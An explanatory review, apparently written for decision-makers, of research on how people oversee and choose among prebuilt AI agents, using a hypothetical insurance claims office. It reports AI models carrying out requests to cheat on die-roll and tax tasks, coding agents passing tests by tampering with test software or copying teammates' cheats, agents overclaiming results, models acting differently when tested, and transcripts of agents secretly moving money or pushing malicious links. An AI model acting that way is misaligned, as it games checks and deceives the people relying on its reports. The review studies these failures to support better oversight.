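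Their explanation is that an operator who compares the missiles herself may remember an intelligence report that another target is about to appear, and save a missile for it. If she starts from a finished recommendation, she skips the step where that report would have mattered. The insurance manager skips every step of every claim, so facts that only she knows are unlikely to affect the result.

### Two answers on the screen

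A more recent experiment is closer to choosing from a menu. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked whether people and GPT-5-mini, a small language model from 2025, could do better together than either could alone. The questions covered science, reading comprehension, fact-finding, and whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously.

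For the questions where the model was least confident, 46 online participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. They then gave their own answer.

| Was the model's own answer right? | People alone | People shown two answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (46 questions) | 43.5% correct | 60.9% correct | 17.4 points |
| No (76 questions) | 19.3% correct | 24.6% correct | 5.3 points, not significant |

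When the model was wrong, participants adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. They were right in 22% of those cases, compared with 29% when they rejected it.

The participants' task resembles choosing among prebuilt agents because both answers are already finished, and the participants have to judge them largely by how they look. Both answers also come from one model, so they can share a fault. The participants could ignore both and write their own, much as a manager who is allowed to run none of the agents can send the claims to her staff.

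People could reject both suggestions, but they didn't always do so when both were wrong. On 15 such questions, most people working alone had answered correctly, but most who saw the suggestions answered incorrectly. On 18 others, most people who saw the suggestions still answered correctly.

On 20 questions, most people answered wrongly even though one of the two suggestions was right. In two of the hardest sets of questions, the right answer was often listed second, and Xu and colleagues suspect that people fixated on the first. If so, the order in which a company lists its agents might affect which one people choose.

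The difference between the two gains could be due to chance. If the true gains were equal, a gap this large would appear about 9% of the time, according to a rough calculation from the published margins of error. All the participants were laypeople, and experts might have caught more of the model's mistakes.

The same study measured how much accuracy could improve if people overruled the model at the right times. The model answered 68.9% of the full set of questions correctly. On another 8.9%, it was wrong while most people were right, so someone who knew exactly when to overrule it could have reached roughly 78%. Xu and colleagues tried several rules that chose between the human answer and the model's based on how confident each was, and the best rule reached 69.3%. People knew enough to correct many of the model's errors, but the rules didn't reliably distinguish those errors from the questions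 it got right.

### Tutors who override and doctors who trust

Expertise helps people judge an AI's verdicts less than one might hope. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Both groups were right about 70% of the time on their own. When they also saw verdicts from GPT-4, which was right 80% of the time, their averages ranged from 70% to 77%, depending on the group and the display. Both groups would therefore have done better on average by accepting every verdict.

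When GPT-4 was wrong and participants saw only its verdict, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the others 76%. Without any verdict, both groups had been wrong on a little over half of such cases. The tutors resisted bad advice better, but they also overrode more good advice and did worse overall. Expertise may not have been the cause, since the groups also differed in age, with the tutors averaging 22 and the others 39. Chen and colleagues had also arranged for the first five verdicts to be right, so that participants would not lose confidence early.

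An experienced claims handler who often steps in might be less accurate than a novice who leaves a good agent alone. But accuracy counts all mistakes equally. If wrongly refusing emergency surgery is far worse than paying a false claim for a bicycle, the handler's interventions could still be worthwhile.

One person can also make both kinds of error. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had people solve 30 problems in a row. In one version, doctors diagnosed a patient from written symptoms, saw a simulated AI's diagnosis and its stated confidence, and could then change their own diagnosis. Afterwards they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

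| When the doctor first disagreed with the AI | Trust level | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong diagnosis | 26% at high trust | 8% |
| Rejected a right diagnosis | 68% at low trust | 40% |

Srinivasan and Thomason did not assign trust at random, so other traits of doctors who trust AI easily may explain some of this difference. But trust also changed with experience, and they argue that it biased the next decision. If the insurance manager is like these doctors, she will be slowest to notice a fault in A after a long run of good summaries, and quickest to drop a sound agent after a bad week. The doctors learned the right answer every time, whereas she learns it only for the claims that an auditor checks.

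### Switching too soon

People who have seen an algorithm make a mistake tend to abandon it, even when it does better than the alternative. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this *algorithm aversion*. It is the opposite of automation bias. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats it as one form of underreliance, in which people ignore accurate recommendations or avoid a system altogether. The paper attributes underreliance partly to distrust after past errors and partly to people overestimating their own abilities.

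An operator who can switch freely can act on this impulse every day. Suppose, as before, that agent A wrongly refuses 2% of claims and agent B 1%, and that the auditor checks 50 claims a day. The manager switches agents whenever the day's check finds too many mistakes. How well she does depends on how many mistakes she tolerates.

| She switches after a day with at least | Days on which the better agent runs | Average time between switches | Wrongful refusals a day |
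|---|---|---|---|
| One mistake | 62% | 2 days | 13.8 |
| Two mistakes | 75% | 7 to 8 days | 12.5 |
| Three mistakes | 85% | 43 days | 11.5 |

If she kept B throughout, there would be ten wrongful refusals a day, and picking an agent by tossing a coin each morning would give 15. A manager who replaces an agent at the first mistake therefore gains little from having a better agent on her menu. Even B shows at least one mistake in about 40% of the daily checks, so she keeps dropping it. (Investors who change fund managers too readily may be making the same error.)

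Waiting for three mistakes causes little delay when a fault is serious. If A suddenly began wrongly refusing 5% of claims, the three-mistake rule would remove it after about two days on average. The manager could do better still by keeping a running total for each agent, because these rules use only the current day's check.

Aversion and automation bias apply to different faults, so they do not cancel each other out. People lose faith in a system over mistakes they see, and they make omission errors when they miss mistakes that nobody points out. The manager might replace B because one refused storm claim reached the newspapers, and keep A for months while it wrongly refuses ten people a day who never complain. People who are free to switch are therefore likely to switch too often after conspicuous mistakes and too rarely after less visible ones.

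### What helped people catch errors

Several measures have improved people's use of automated advice, but the gains are uneven, and some sensible-sounding measures did nothing.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Teaching people about both kinds of error | Wrong instructions followed fell from 3.84 to 2.59 of six; missed events did not fall significantly (Skitka) |
| Telling people that they must verify, or adding the word "Verify" to each instruction | No significant effect (Skitka) |
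| Showing reasons why the advice may be wrong, when trust is high | Acceptance of wrong advice fell by 10–23%, and accuracy rose by 8–20% (Srinivasan and Thomason) |
| Forcing a ten-second pause, when trust is high | Better decisions on science questions (Srinivasan and Thomason) |
| Adding a written explanation to each verdict | People accepted more wrong verdicts, took about five seconds longer and were not significantly more accurate (Chen and colleagues) |

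Training made people better at rejecting wrong prompts. The insurance manager needs that skill, but she would mostly be looking for faults without a prompt, and none of the measures Skitka tested helped people miss fewer of those.

The timing of a measure seems to matter as much as its content. Reasons for doubt worked less well when people saw them with every piece of advice. When the AI overstated its confidence, participants with high trust did worse with constant reasons for doubt than with none. But good timing depends on knowing how much somebody trusts the system. Srinivasan and Thomason asked participants about their trust after every problem, and their attempts to estimate it from behaviour alone were too inaccurate to use. A company could use a cruder form of timing by scheduling a careful audit after every long run of good summaries, when the manager is least inclined to ask for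 one.

Displaying a system's confidence helps only if the confidence is informative. Xu and colleagues found that, across all their questions, a right answer from GPT-5-mini had a higher confidence score than a wrong one about 80% of the time. For questions about whether an assistant was behaving deceptively, the figure was about 50%. An overseer who checked only the low-confidence verdicts would therefore find many ordinary mistakes, but for verdicts on deception she would do no better than if she chose which ones to check at random. Even informative scores don't ensure good judgement, since the doctors who accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses at high trust were shown a confidence figure.

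### Deciding when to end an agent's run

The studies discussed so far concern single pieces of advice. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) describes a setup much closer to switching. A human operator has a pretrained agent that she can't change. At any step she can stop it and take over for a fixed number of steps, h, at a cost, c. The agent then resumes.

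Taking over is worthwhile when

(expected result if she takes over for h steps) − (expected result if the agent carries on) > c

In the insurance office, h might be a week in which staff decide the claims, and c might be the cost of their overtime. The operator can't apply the rule without knowing what the agent would do next. Menkes and colleagues therefore tried to teach people in advance how the agent would behave, by showing them a few well-chosen examples of its behaviour.

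To choose the examples, they trained a small program on a handful of recorded drives and scored that set by how well the program predicted the agent's actions in situations it hadn't seen. A search procedure then combined and varied promising sets to find one with a high score.

The agent in the experiment drove a simulated car on a four-lane motorway. It drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it did only one thing, such as accelerating. Each of the 160 participants watched five drives from either a high-scoring or a low-scoring set. For each of ten pairs of paused scenes, they then chose the scene where they would take over, though only five pairs had a right answer.

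Participants who had watched the high-scoring drives chose better and were more likely to recognise the left lane as the problem. If the choice of drives had made no difference, a result like this would occur by chance about 2% of the time. This is encouraging for buyers because the method needs only recordings of an agent at work, unlike the full method of comparing agents by their disagreements.

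However, the experiment left out the hardest part of the job, which is noticing when to take over. Every scored pair contained a scene that called for a takeover, and the pause showed participants when to decide. They didn't have to watch hours of good driving to catch the one moment that mattered, and they couldn't harm the result by taking over too often. Menkes and colleagues also compared good examples with poor ones, so the experiment doesn't show how people would do without examples.

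In a pilot study, people who saw a crash in the examples tended to match those examples to other scenes with crashes, whatever the agent's speed or lane-changing habits. The crash apparently outweighed subtler information about how the agent drove, which fits the idea that operators overreact to the mistakes they see.

### From single recommendations to a daily summary

In almost all of these experiments, people could examine the case they were judging. The students had accurate gauges on the same screen as the aid, and the doctors had the patient's symptoms. The insurance manager sees no individual claims, so in that respect the experiments probably make her position look better than it is.

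In other respects, the experiments may make choosing among agents look like worse oversight than it is. The students in the flight simulator had about ten seconds to respond to a gauge while steering with a joystick, but a person choosing among agents can spend an hour on a summary. She also doesn't face a new, persuasive recommendation a thousand times a day. And totals can reveal patterns that are hard to see in single decisions.

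Suppose A normally refuses 100 of its 1,000 daily claims, all correctly, and a new fault adds ten wrongful refusals a day. Ordinary variation would produce 110 or more refusals about one day in six, so she could learn almost nothing from a single summary. If everything else stayed the same and she knew A's normal rate, about seven days of totals would give her an 80% chance of detecting the change. This is faster than the auditor's 46 days for a difference of the same size because the summary covers every claim.

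But other conditions rarely stay the same. A storm or a wave of fraud can also raise the number of refusals, and the total doesn't show what caused the increase. If the fault made A refuse ten valid claims and pay ten false ones, the total wouldn't change.

A summary can also leave out what an overseer needs to know. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break each question into smaller ones, answer those it was confident about, and pass the rest to people. In one transcript, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model asked ten questions about gardening, the topic of the conversation, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model asked 14 questions about things like spreadsheet columns and answered all of them with high confidence. This method got every question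 about deception wrong, though there were few of them. A claims summary could fail the same way if it accurately reported only how many files A processed and how quickly.

Nobody seems to have tested the manager's situation directly. Researchers could give experienced claims managers only daily totals from several prebuilt agents, introduce a fault in one agent on an undisclosed day, and let the managers switch whenever they like. They would need to record how many days the faulty agent kept running and how often managers replaced an agent that was working properly.

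## Experiments on whether choosers own what the agent does

Noticing a fault helps only if the manager wants to fix it. She can pick a harsh agent to raise her bonus without refusing any claims herself, so it matters whether people are as honest when they choose an agent as when they do the work, and whom others blame when the agent does harm.

### A die roll that pays for lying

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies of honesty with more than 8,000 participants. Most of the work used a standard task in which people see a die roll, report the number and earn one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

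In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or have a simple program report them. Those with a program controlled it in one of three ways.

| Who reported | What the participant decided | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Each of the ten reports | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Which number to report for each face of the die | About 75% |
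| A program trained on examples | Which of three datasets to train it on: honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest | About 50% |
| A program given a goal | A setting on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

In a second study, 801 people could report for themselves if they preferred. About half of those offered a program used it, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

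Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in what people have to admit to themselves. Someone who writes rules must spell out the lie ("if the die shows 1, report 6"), while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine.

The method of counting may account for part of the drop. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so random choices would have been honest 14% of the time, close to the actual rate. But not all the choices were random, because between a third and a half of the dishonest participants chose "maximize profit", the most extreme setting, whereas random choice would have put a sixth of them there. With the three datasets, random choice would have made a third of participants honest. About half were honest, which is still far below 95%.

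### Picking an agent by its record

Choosing a dataset is the closest of these four arrangements to choosing from a menu. Participants looked at three ready-made records of behaviour, picked one and gave no instructions. Each record showed ten rolls but only five reports, to imitate the incomplete view that people usually have of training data. A separate group predicted how a program trained on each dataset would behave, and the most common predictions were right, so participants could still tell roughly what they were getting. The insurance manager does something similar when she reads three test reports and picks agent A.

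The manager's situation still differs from the participants' in important ways. They chose data to train a program on, whereas she chooses among agents a vendor has already finished, so she may feel even less involved in what the agents do. The datasets differed only in honesty, but real agents also differ in price and speed, which gives a manager who wants lower payouts a respectable reason for picking the harshest one. On the other hand, the participants' lies cost only the researchers, and only a few cents, so a manager who pictures a family with a flooded house may be more scrupulous than they were.

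A supplementary study removed the first of these differences. Participants chose a human or machine agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents of both kinds and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine.

People also do this with human delegates. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber on sharing money with a stranger. People who could choose someone to decide for them tended to pick whoever would give away the least, and the strangers received less than when people decided for themselves.

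Operators who can instruct an agent may behave better than those who can only choose one. When Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, about 25% said they had meant to ask for some cheating. That is about the same rate as with explicit rules and half the rate with datasets. Independent raters put the figure at 40%. Taking away the manager's power to instruct an agent may therefore also remove a reason for her to be honest with herself about what she wants from it.

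### When the cooperative agent also pays

Choosing an agent doesn't always make people behave worse. Fernández Domingos and colleagues had groups of six play a ten-round game. Each person started with 40 units of money and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pot each round. If the pot reached 120, everyone kept their remaining money. If it didn't, there was a 90% chance that everyone lost it.

In one version, each participant picked one of five prebuilt agents to play for them and could not intervene afterward. Thirteen of 15 groups reached the target, compared with eight of 12 groups who played for themselves. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time, so the success rates are weak evidence of a real difference. The choice of agents is more informative, because participants more often picked the agent that always gave 4, and less often picked the agent that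 never gave anything, than a model of human play predicted.

The two sets of results probably differ because the incentives differed. Participants in the die-roll task earned less by being honest, while those in the group game risked losing their own savings if they picked a selfish agent. A manager whose bonus depends on low payouts is in the same position as the die-roll participants. If her bonus depended on correct decisions instead, the agent that earned her the largest bonus would also be the one that treated policyholders best.

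Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that an agent can also work as a *commitment device*, which holds people to a plan when they are later tempted to abandon it. Someone who plays for herself may stop contributing once she suspects the others of holding back, but someone who has picked a generous agent can't stop partway through. By the same logic, a manager who must keep a fair agent all year can't make it harsher after an expensive storm. Letting her switch agents would allow her to correct a fault, but also to bring in a harsher agent when she is tempted to.

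### Agents that carry out dishonest requests

A manager who delegates to people has some protection against her own bad intentions, because those people may refuse to act on them. Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions to human agents and to language models. The human agents earned a bonus for doing what the writer had wanted, so refusing cost them money. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, reports how often each group fully carried out requests to cheat as much as possible.

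| Task | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Declaring income for tax | 26% | 61% |

In the tax task, the tax went to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity. Three other models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, also carried out most of the dishonest requests in both tasks. All four date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently.

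The insurance manager can't ask A to cheat, so these rates don't apply to her directly. But if A's maker built it to refuse doubtful claims, no clerk has to carry out the refusals. Clerks who had to refuse valid claims by hand might object, leak the story or resign.

Köbis and colleagues tested six safeguards, from a general reminder about fairness to a flat ban on misreporting, placed either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. The flat ban at the end of the request worked best. A manager who can only choose an agent can't use this safeguard, because she doesn't write a request.

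### The appeal of a little control

Many people who dislike handing work to a machine seem to be satisfied with a token amount of control over it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how well high-school students had done in a maths test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus.

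Some participants could either use the model unchanged or not use it at all, much like a manager who can run a single prebuilt agent or none. Of these participants, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles. A second study with 816 people varied how far they could adjust the forecasts.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model |
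|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

An adjustment of 2 percentiles can do little to reduce an average error of 17.5, yet it won over nearly as many people as an adjustment of 10. This benefited participants in the experiment, because the model generally beat their own forecasts and those who could adjust it earned more. But a vendor could presumably win acceptance for a poor claims agent in the same way, by adding a "strictness" slider that changes one decision in a thousand. A manager's willingness to work with an agent is therefore weak evidence of how much control she has over it.

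In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave users settings for a social media feed. Some settings worked, and others produced random results. Users were more satisfied when they had a setting, whether or not it worked. When the feed didn't match their expectations, they often took responsibility, even if the setting was random.

The gain in satisfaction has not replicated well. In the original experiment, it was about one point on a seven-point scale. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, repeated the test with 762 American adults, and the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points. Fewer than a third of the people who had a slider used it. Vaccaro worked on both studies.

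Choosing in itself also does less to make people feel in control than psychologists once thought. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, 2020) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Choosing among equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely made people think they were more likely to get a good result. So if the manager knows that agents A, B and C share a fault, picking one probably won't make her think she has dealt with it. The danger is greater if she doesn't know that the agents share the fault.

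### Who gets the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little power to prevent the failure. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, except that the person's taking the blame protects the technology and its makers rather than the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Much of the blame went to the pilots, although years of relying on automation had left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

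The insurance manager fits this description uncomfortably well, since she signed for A and its designers work for another company.

Elish's argument rests on case histories, and experiments support it only in part. Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine, but when both had, they blamed the machine less. How much the public blames someone for picking A may therefore depend on whether it regards the choice as a mistake, which is easy to do after A has refused a thousand valid claims.

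Observers may also object to the delegation itself. Gogoll and Uhl found in *Rage Against the Machine* (2018) that observers were fairly critical of people who gave a machine a task that affected someone else.

People who delegate a decision to another person shift some of the blame away from themselves. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe an experiment by Bartling and Fischbacher in which people could punish an unfair division of money. Delegating the decision shifted the punishment to the delegate. But nobody can fine agent A, so angry policyholders would have to hold its vendor, the insurance company or the manager responsible.

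None of these observers judged a person who had to pick one agent from a fixed menu. They might have excused her because she had no better option, or blamed her because choosing was her whole job.

### Less restraint without less blame

Choosing an agent may thus make the manager less scrupulous without sparing her the blame. Fear of blame would keep her honest only if managers were blamed for bad choices, but they are mostly blamed for visible harm. Suppose one manager picks A because its test report shows that it refuses valid claims, which will increase her bonus. Another picks A after a fair test that happened to miss the fault. Both would get the same bad press if newspapers reported the refusals, and none if nobody complained.

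It also isn't clear whether choosers feel less responsible. Köbis and colleagues asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt, and found no clear pattern in the answers.

A company could tell the two managers apart if it recorded what each knew when she chose. It could also ask each manager to write down which valid claims she expects the agent to refuse, and why she accepts that. Köbis and colleagues recommend against designs that let people claim they didn't know what a machine would do. Participants who had to state their wishes explicitly were more honest than those who picked a dataset, so writing might help managers too. Showing managers the agents' records would not be enough, because the participants who chose dishonest datasets had seen the records.

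Köbis and colleagues also suggest that people should always have the option not to delegate. For the insurance manager, that means the option to run none of the agents. In two of their studies, 74% of participants said they would rather do such a task themselves next time. But the option seems to help mainly by sparing people from delegating when they don't want to. Participants who were free to report for themselves and used a program anyway were about as dishonest as those who had to use one.

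## Tests and audits of the agents on offer

Even an honest manager gains little from choosing if agents A, B and C make the same mistakes, or if she can't find out how they differ. Researchers have measured how much AI models' mistakes overlap, how much vendors publish about their agents, and how often buyers test what they have bought. Much of this evidence is about the language models that most current agents run on, rather than whole agents.

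### Models that give the same wrong answer

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures shared faults using only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, counting how often they gave the same wrong answer. The questions were multiple choice, so some matches would occur by chance.

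| Source of the answers | Models | Matches expected by chance | Matches found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard, 14,042 questions | 71 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard, 12,032 questions | 349 | 13% | 42% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design gave matching answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had announced any connection. A buyer who kept one as a replacement for the other would have had almost no choice between them.

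Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that a language model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Similarly, if A refuses a policyholder's valid claim, B and C may well refuse it too.

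Two agents that wrongly refuse a claim have necessarily given the same answer, so counting identical wrong answers is not a useful measure of how similar the agents are. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) builds on a measure that does work for claims. Suppose agents A and B each decide 90% of a set of hard claims correctly.

1. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 81% of the claims and both wrong on 1%, so they would match on 82%.
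2. Suppose they actually match on 91%, which is 9 points above chance.
3. The largest possible excess over chance is 18 points, so the score is 9/18, or 0.5.

A score of 0 means the mistakes overlap only by chance, and 1 means they overlap completely. At 0.5, B also gets wrong 55% of the questions A gets wrong, compared with 10% if their mistakes were independent. Goel and colleagues' own version, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to each answer.

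### Whether better models are more alike

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By a standard approximation, n judges with correlation ρ provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, so these three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

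Nobody has measured this correlation for claims agents. If it were 0.56 and A and B each wrongly refused 2% of claims, B would also refuse about 57% of the claims that A wrongly refused. Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one (a model whose files anyone can download) gave a correlation of only 0.07, which would lower the overlap to about 9%. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so the manager would rarely want to run one, even though it would be a more independent alternative.

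One exception to the trend is *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), in which the two best models, from Anthropic and Google, made nearly unrelated errors across 62 tasks (a correlation of 0.12), while the errors of a group of weaker models were correlated. Some apparent shared errors may also be mistakes in the answer key, which would make the best models' errors look more alike than they are. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) looked for test questions that stronger models seemed to get wrong more often than weaker ones, and found that 81% of these were mislabelled or had no single right answer. Still, most of the evidence suggests that leading models vary less than the number of vendors implies.

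Buying agents from different vendors does only a little to reduce the mistakes they share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used the internal activity of 15 open-weight models to infer which statements each accepted as true. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under a second method of reading the models. Because shared mistakes depend on how often each model is wrong as well as on how much their errors overlap, a more accurate alternative can help more than a more different one.

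People may provide more variety than AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, including the older GPT-4o, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters. This is another reason for an insurance office to keep some claims staff.

### Faults that a whole menu shares

The manager's limit is the share of tasks that every agent on offer gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that with three or more agents, comparing them two at a time can't reveal that share.

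Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 open-ended maths problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems (5.2%). The best model solved 83.6%, and someone who always knew which model would be right could have reached 94.8%. On a set of 79 science questions, there were ten that every model got wrong when it had to write its own answer. When the same questions were multiple choice, at least one model got each of them right. With so many models and so few options, one of them will usually pick the right answer by chance. A decision about whether to pay a claim can be right by chance in a similar way, but working out how much to pay for a flooded kitchen is more like answering an open-ended question.

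Tests of whole agents also find shared faults. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) covers 800 research projects, 100 by each of eight models, and finds overclaimed results in 78% of them. A buyer who wanted an agent that didn't overstate its results would have had trouble finding one among those eight. *ProbeAgent* (2026) compares agents' failures across several hundred generated test environments. Related agents, such as successive versions of a model or one model inside different software, shared more kinds of failure than unrelated ones. That comparison used only nine related pairs, but the manager would be choosing among related agents like these if her three vendors had all built on one model.

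Faults the agents share won't show up as disagreements between them, so she can run A, B and C on the same old claims and have an experienced claims handler check a random sample of the decisions on which all three agree.

Gorbett and colleagues describe an easier check that needs no answer key. Suppose two policyholders each file a claim for the same stolen bicycle as its sole owner. An agent that pays both has made a mistake, whoever owned the bicycle, and if A and B both pay both claims, they share that mistake. In tests, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that contradictions like this exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models' written answers shared. The other shared errors involved no contradiction, as when both agents pay the impostor and refuse the owner.

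Having another AI mark the agents would be cheaper still, but Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models that make the same mistakes as they do. One judge from the Qwen family scored a smaller Qwen model at 71% and a Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on questions with known answers (51% against 41%). The bias remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. An AI judge might therefore recommend the agent whose faults it is least able to detect.

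### What vendors disclose

Before testing an agent, a buyer can read what its vendor has published about it. Staufer and colleagues looked for this information on the 30 agents in their index of products available at the end of 2025.

| Public information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Results of the vendor's own safety tests | 5 |
| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, beyond its underlying model | 4 |
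| Scores on capability tests | 9 |

Business platforms, the kind an insurance office would probably buy, had the most gaps. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 66% of the safety entries on those products, compared with 44% for chat products. Business vendors mostly publish information about data security and compliance. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results. Even with full results from such a test, the manager wouldn't know whether an agent reads the storm clause correctly.

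A vendor may have tested an agent thoroughly without publishing the results, and a large customer might get them by asking. The index therefore covers only what a buyer can learn from public sources. The agents may also offer limited variety, since almost all of those in the index run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The manager should at least ask which model each of her three agents uses.

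### Hospitals that test what they buy

Many US hospitals have bought prebuilt predictive models, which are simpler than agents and estimate things like a patient's risk of getting worse. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of how hospitals use and check these models. According to the University of Minnesota, 2,425 hospitals responded. The study found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from their electronic health record supplier. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias.

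So almost four in ten were relying on someone else's evidence of accuracy, or on none. Hospitals that had built their own tools were more likely to test, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, as were those with higher margins. But buyers who can't change a model, like the insurance manager, have the most need to know its faults before they choose. They may also be the least able to find them, since testing a model takes the same skills and data as building one.

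A later survey by the US health department's technology office, ASTP (2025), found that most hospitals evaluated their predictive models, but fewer evaluated all or most of them. It also found that the share of hospitals using such models grew from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. Three-quarters of hospitals said that several groups were accountable for the evaluation, which could make it hard to tell who should have caught a particular fault.

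These are hospitals' own accounts of whether they tested. They don't show whether a bad result ever led a hospital to drop a model, or how many patients a check covered. A hospital could have answered yes after trying a model on fifty patients or on five thousand.

### When the agent changes under the same name

A test result applies to the version tested, and a new version can behave very differently. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed various models five pieces of code that passed a test by tampering with the testing software. Claude Opus 4.7 then used such a trick in 74% of its own submissions, and Claude Opus 5 in 16%. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) likewise concludes that early reports of cheating by Claude models no longer hold for recent versions.

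Those changes were improvements, and they came with new version numbers. A finished product may change without a new name. Staufer and colleagues note that HubSpot's Breeze selects its underlying model automatically, so the model can change while the customer still sees the same agent on the menu. If A, B and C all run on one model, a single update could introduce the same fault into all three.

If updates changed agent A every month, the insurance manager would never finish a comparison that takes 46 days of checks. Chen avoided this problem by using a fixed, dated version of every model in the study. The manager's company could ask for the same in its contract, or for notice of each update and time to test it. However, a frozen agent also keeps its known faults.

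Some models also behave differently when a situation looks like a test, so a good result in an obvious trial may not carry over to live work.

### How cheating spreads between agents

So far the office has run one agent at a time. If several agents shared the work and read one another's files, the manager's tests of each agent alone could miss behaviour that depends on what the others do. Trading algorithms, for example, may collude without anyone telling them to.

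Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, having fixed the designs and predictions in advance. Each agent got a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tricks and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer. These are the results for GPT-5.6-luna, the model in most of the experiments:

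| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after review by an AI, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

A clean record from solo tests can therefore mislead the manager. Running more trials doesn't fix this, because they all test the agent under the conditions in the first row of the table, while it will work under those in the third or fourth. She could detect the problem before buying by putting an accepted cheat in the files during the test and seeing whether the agent copies it.

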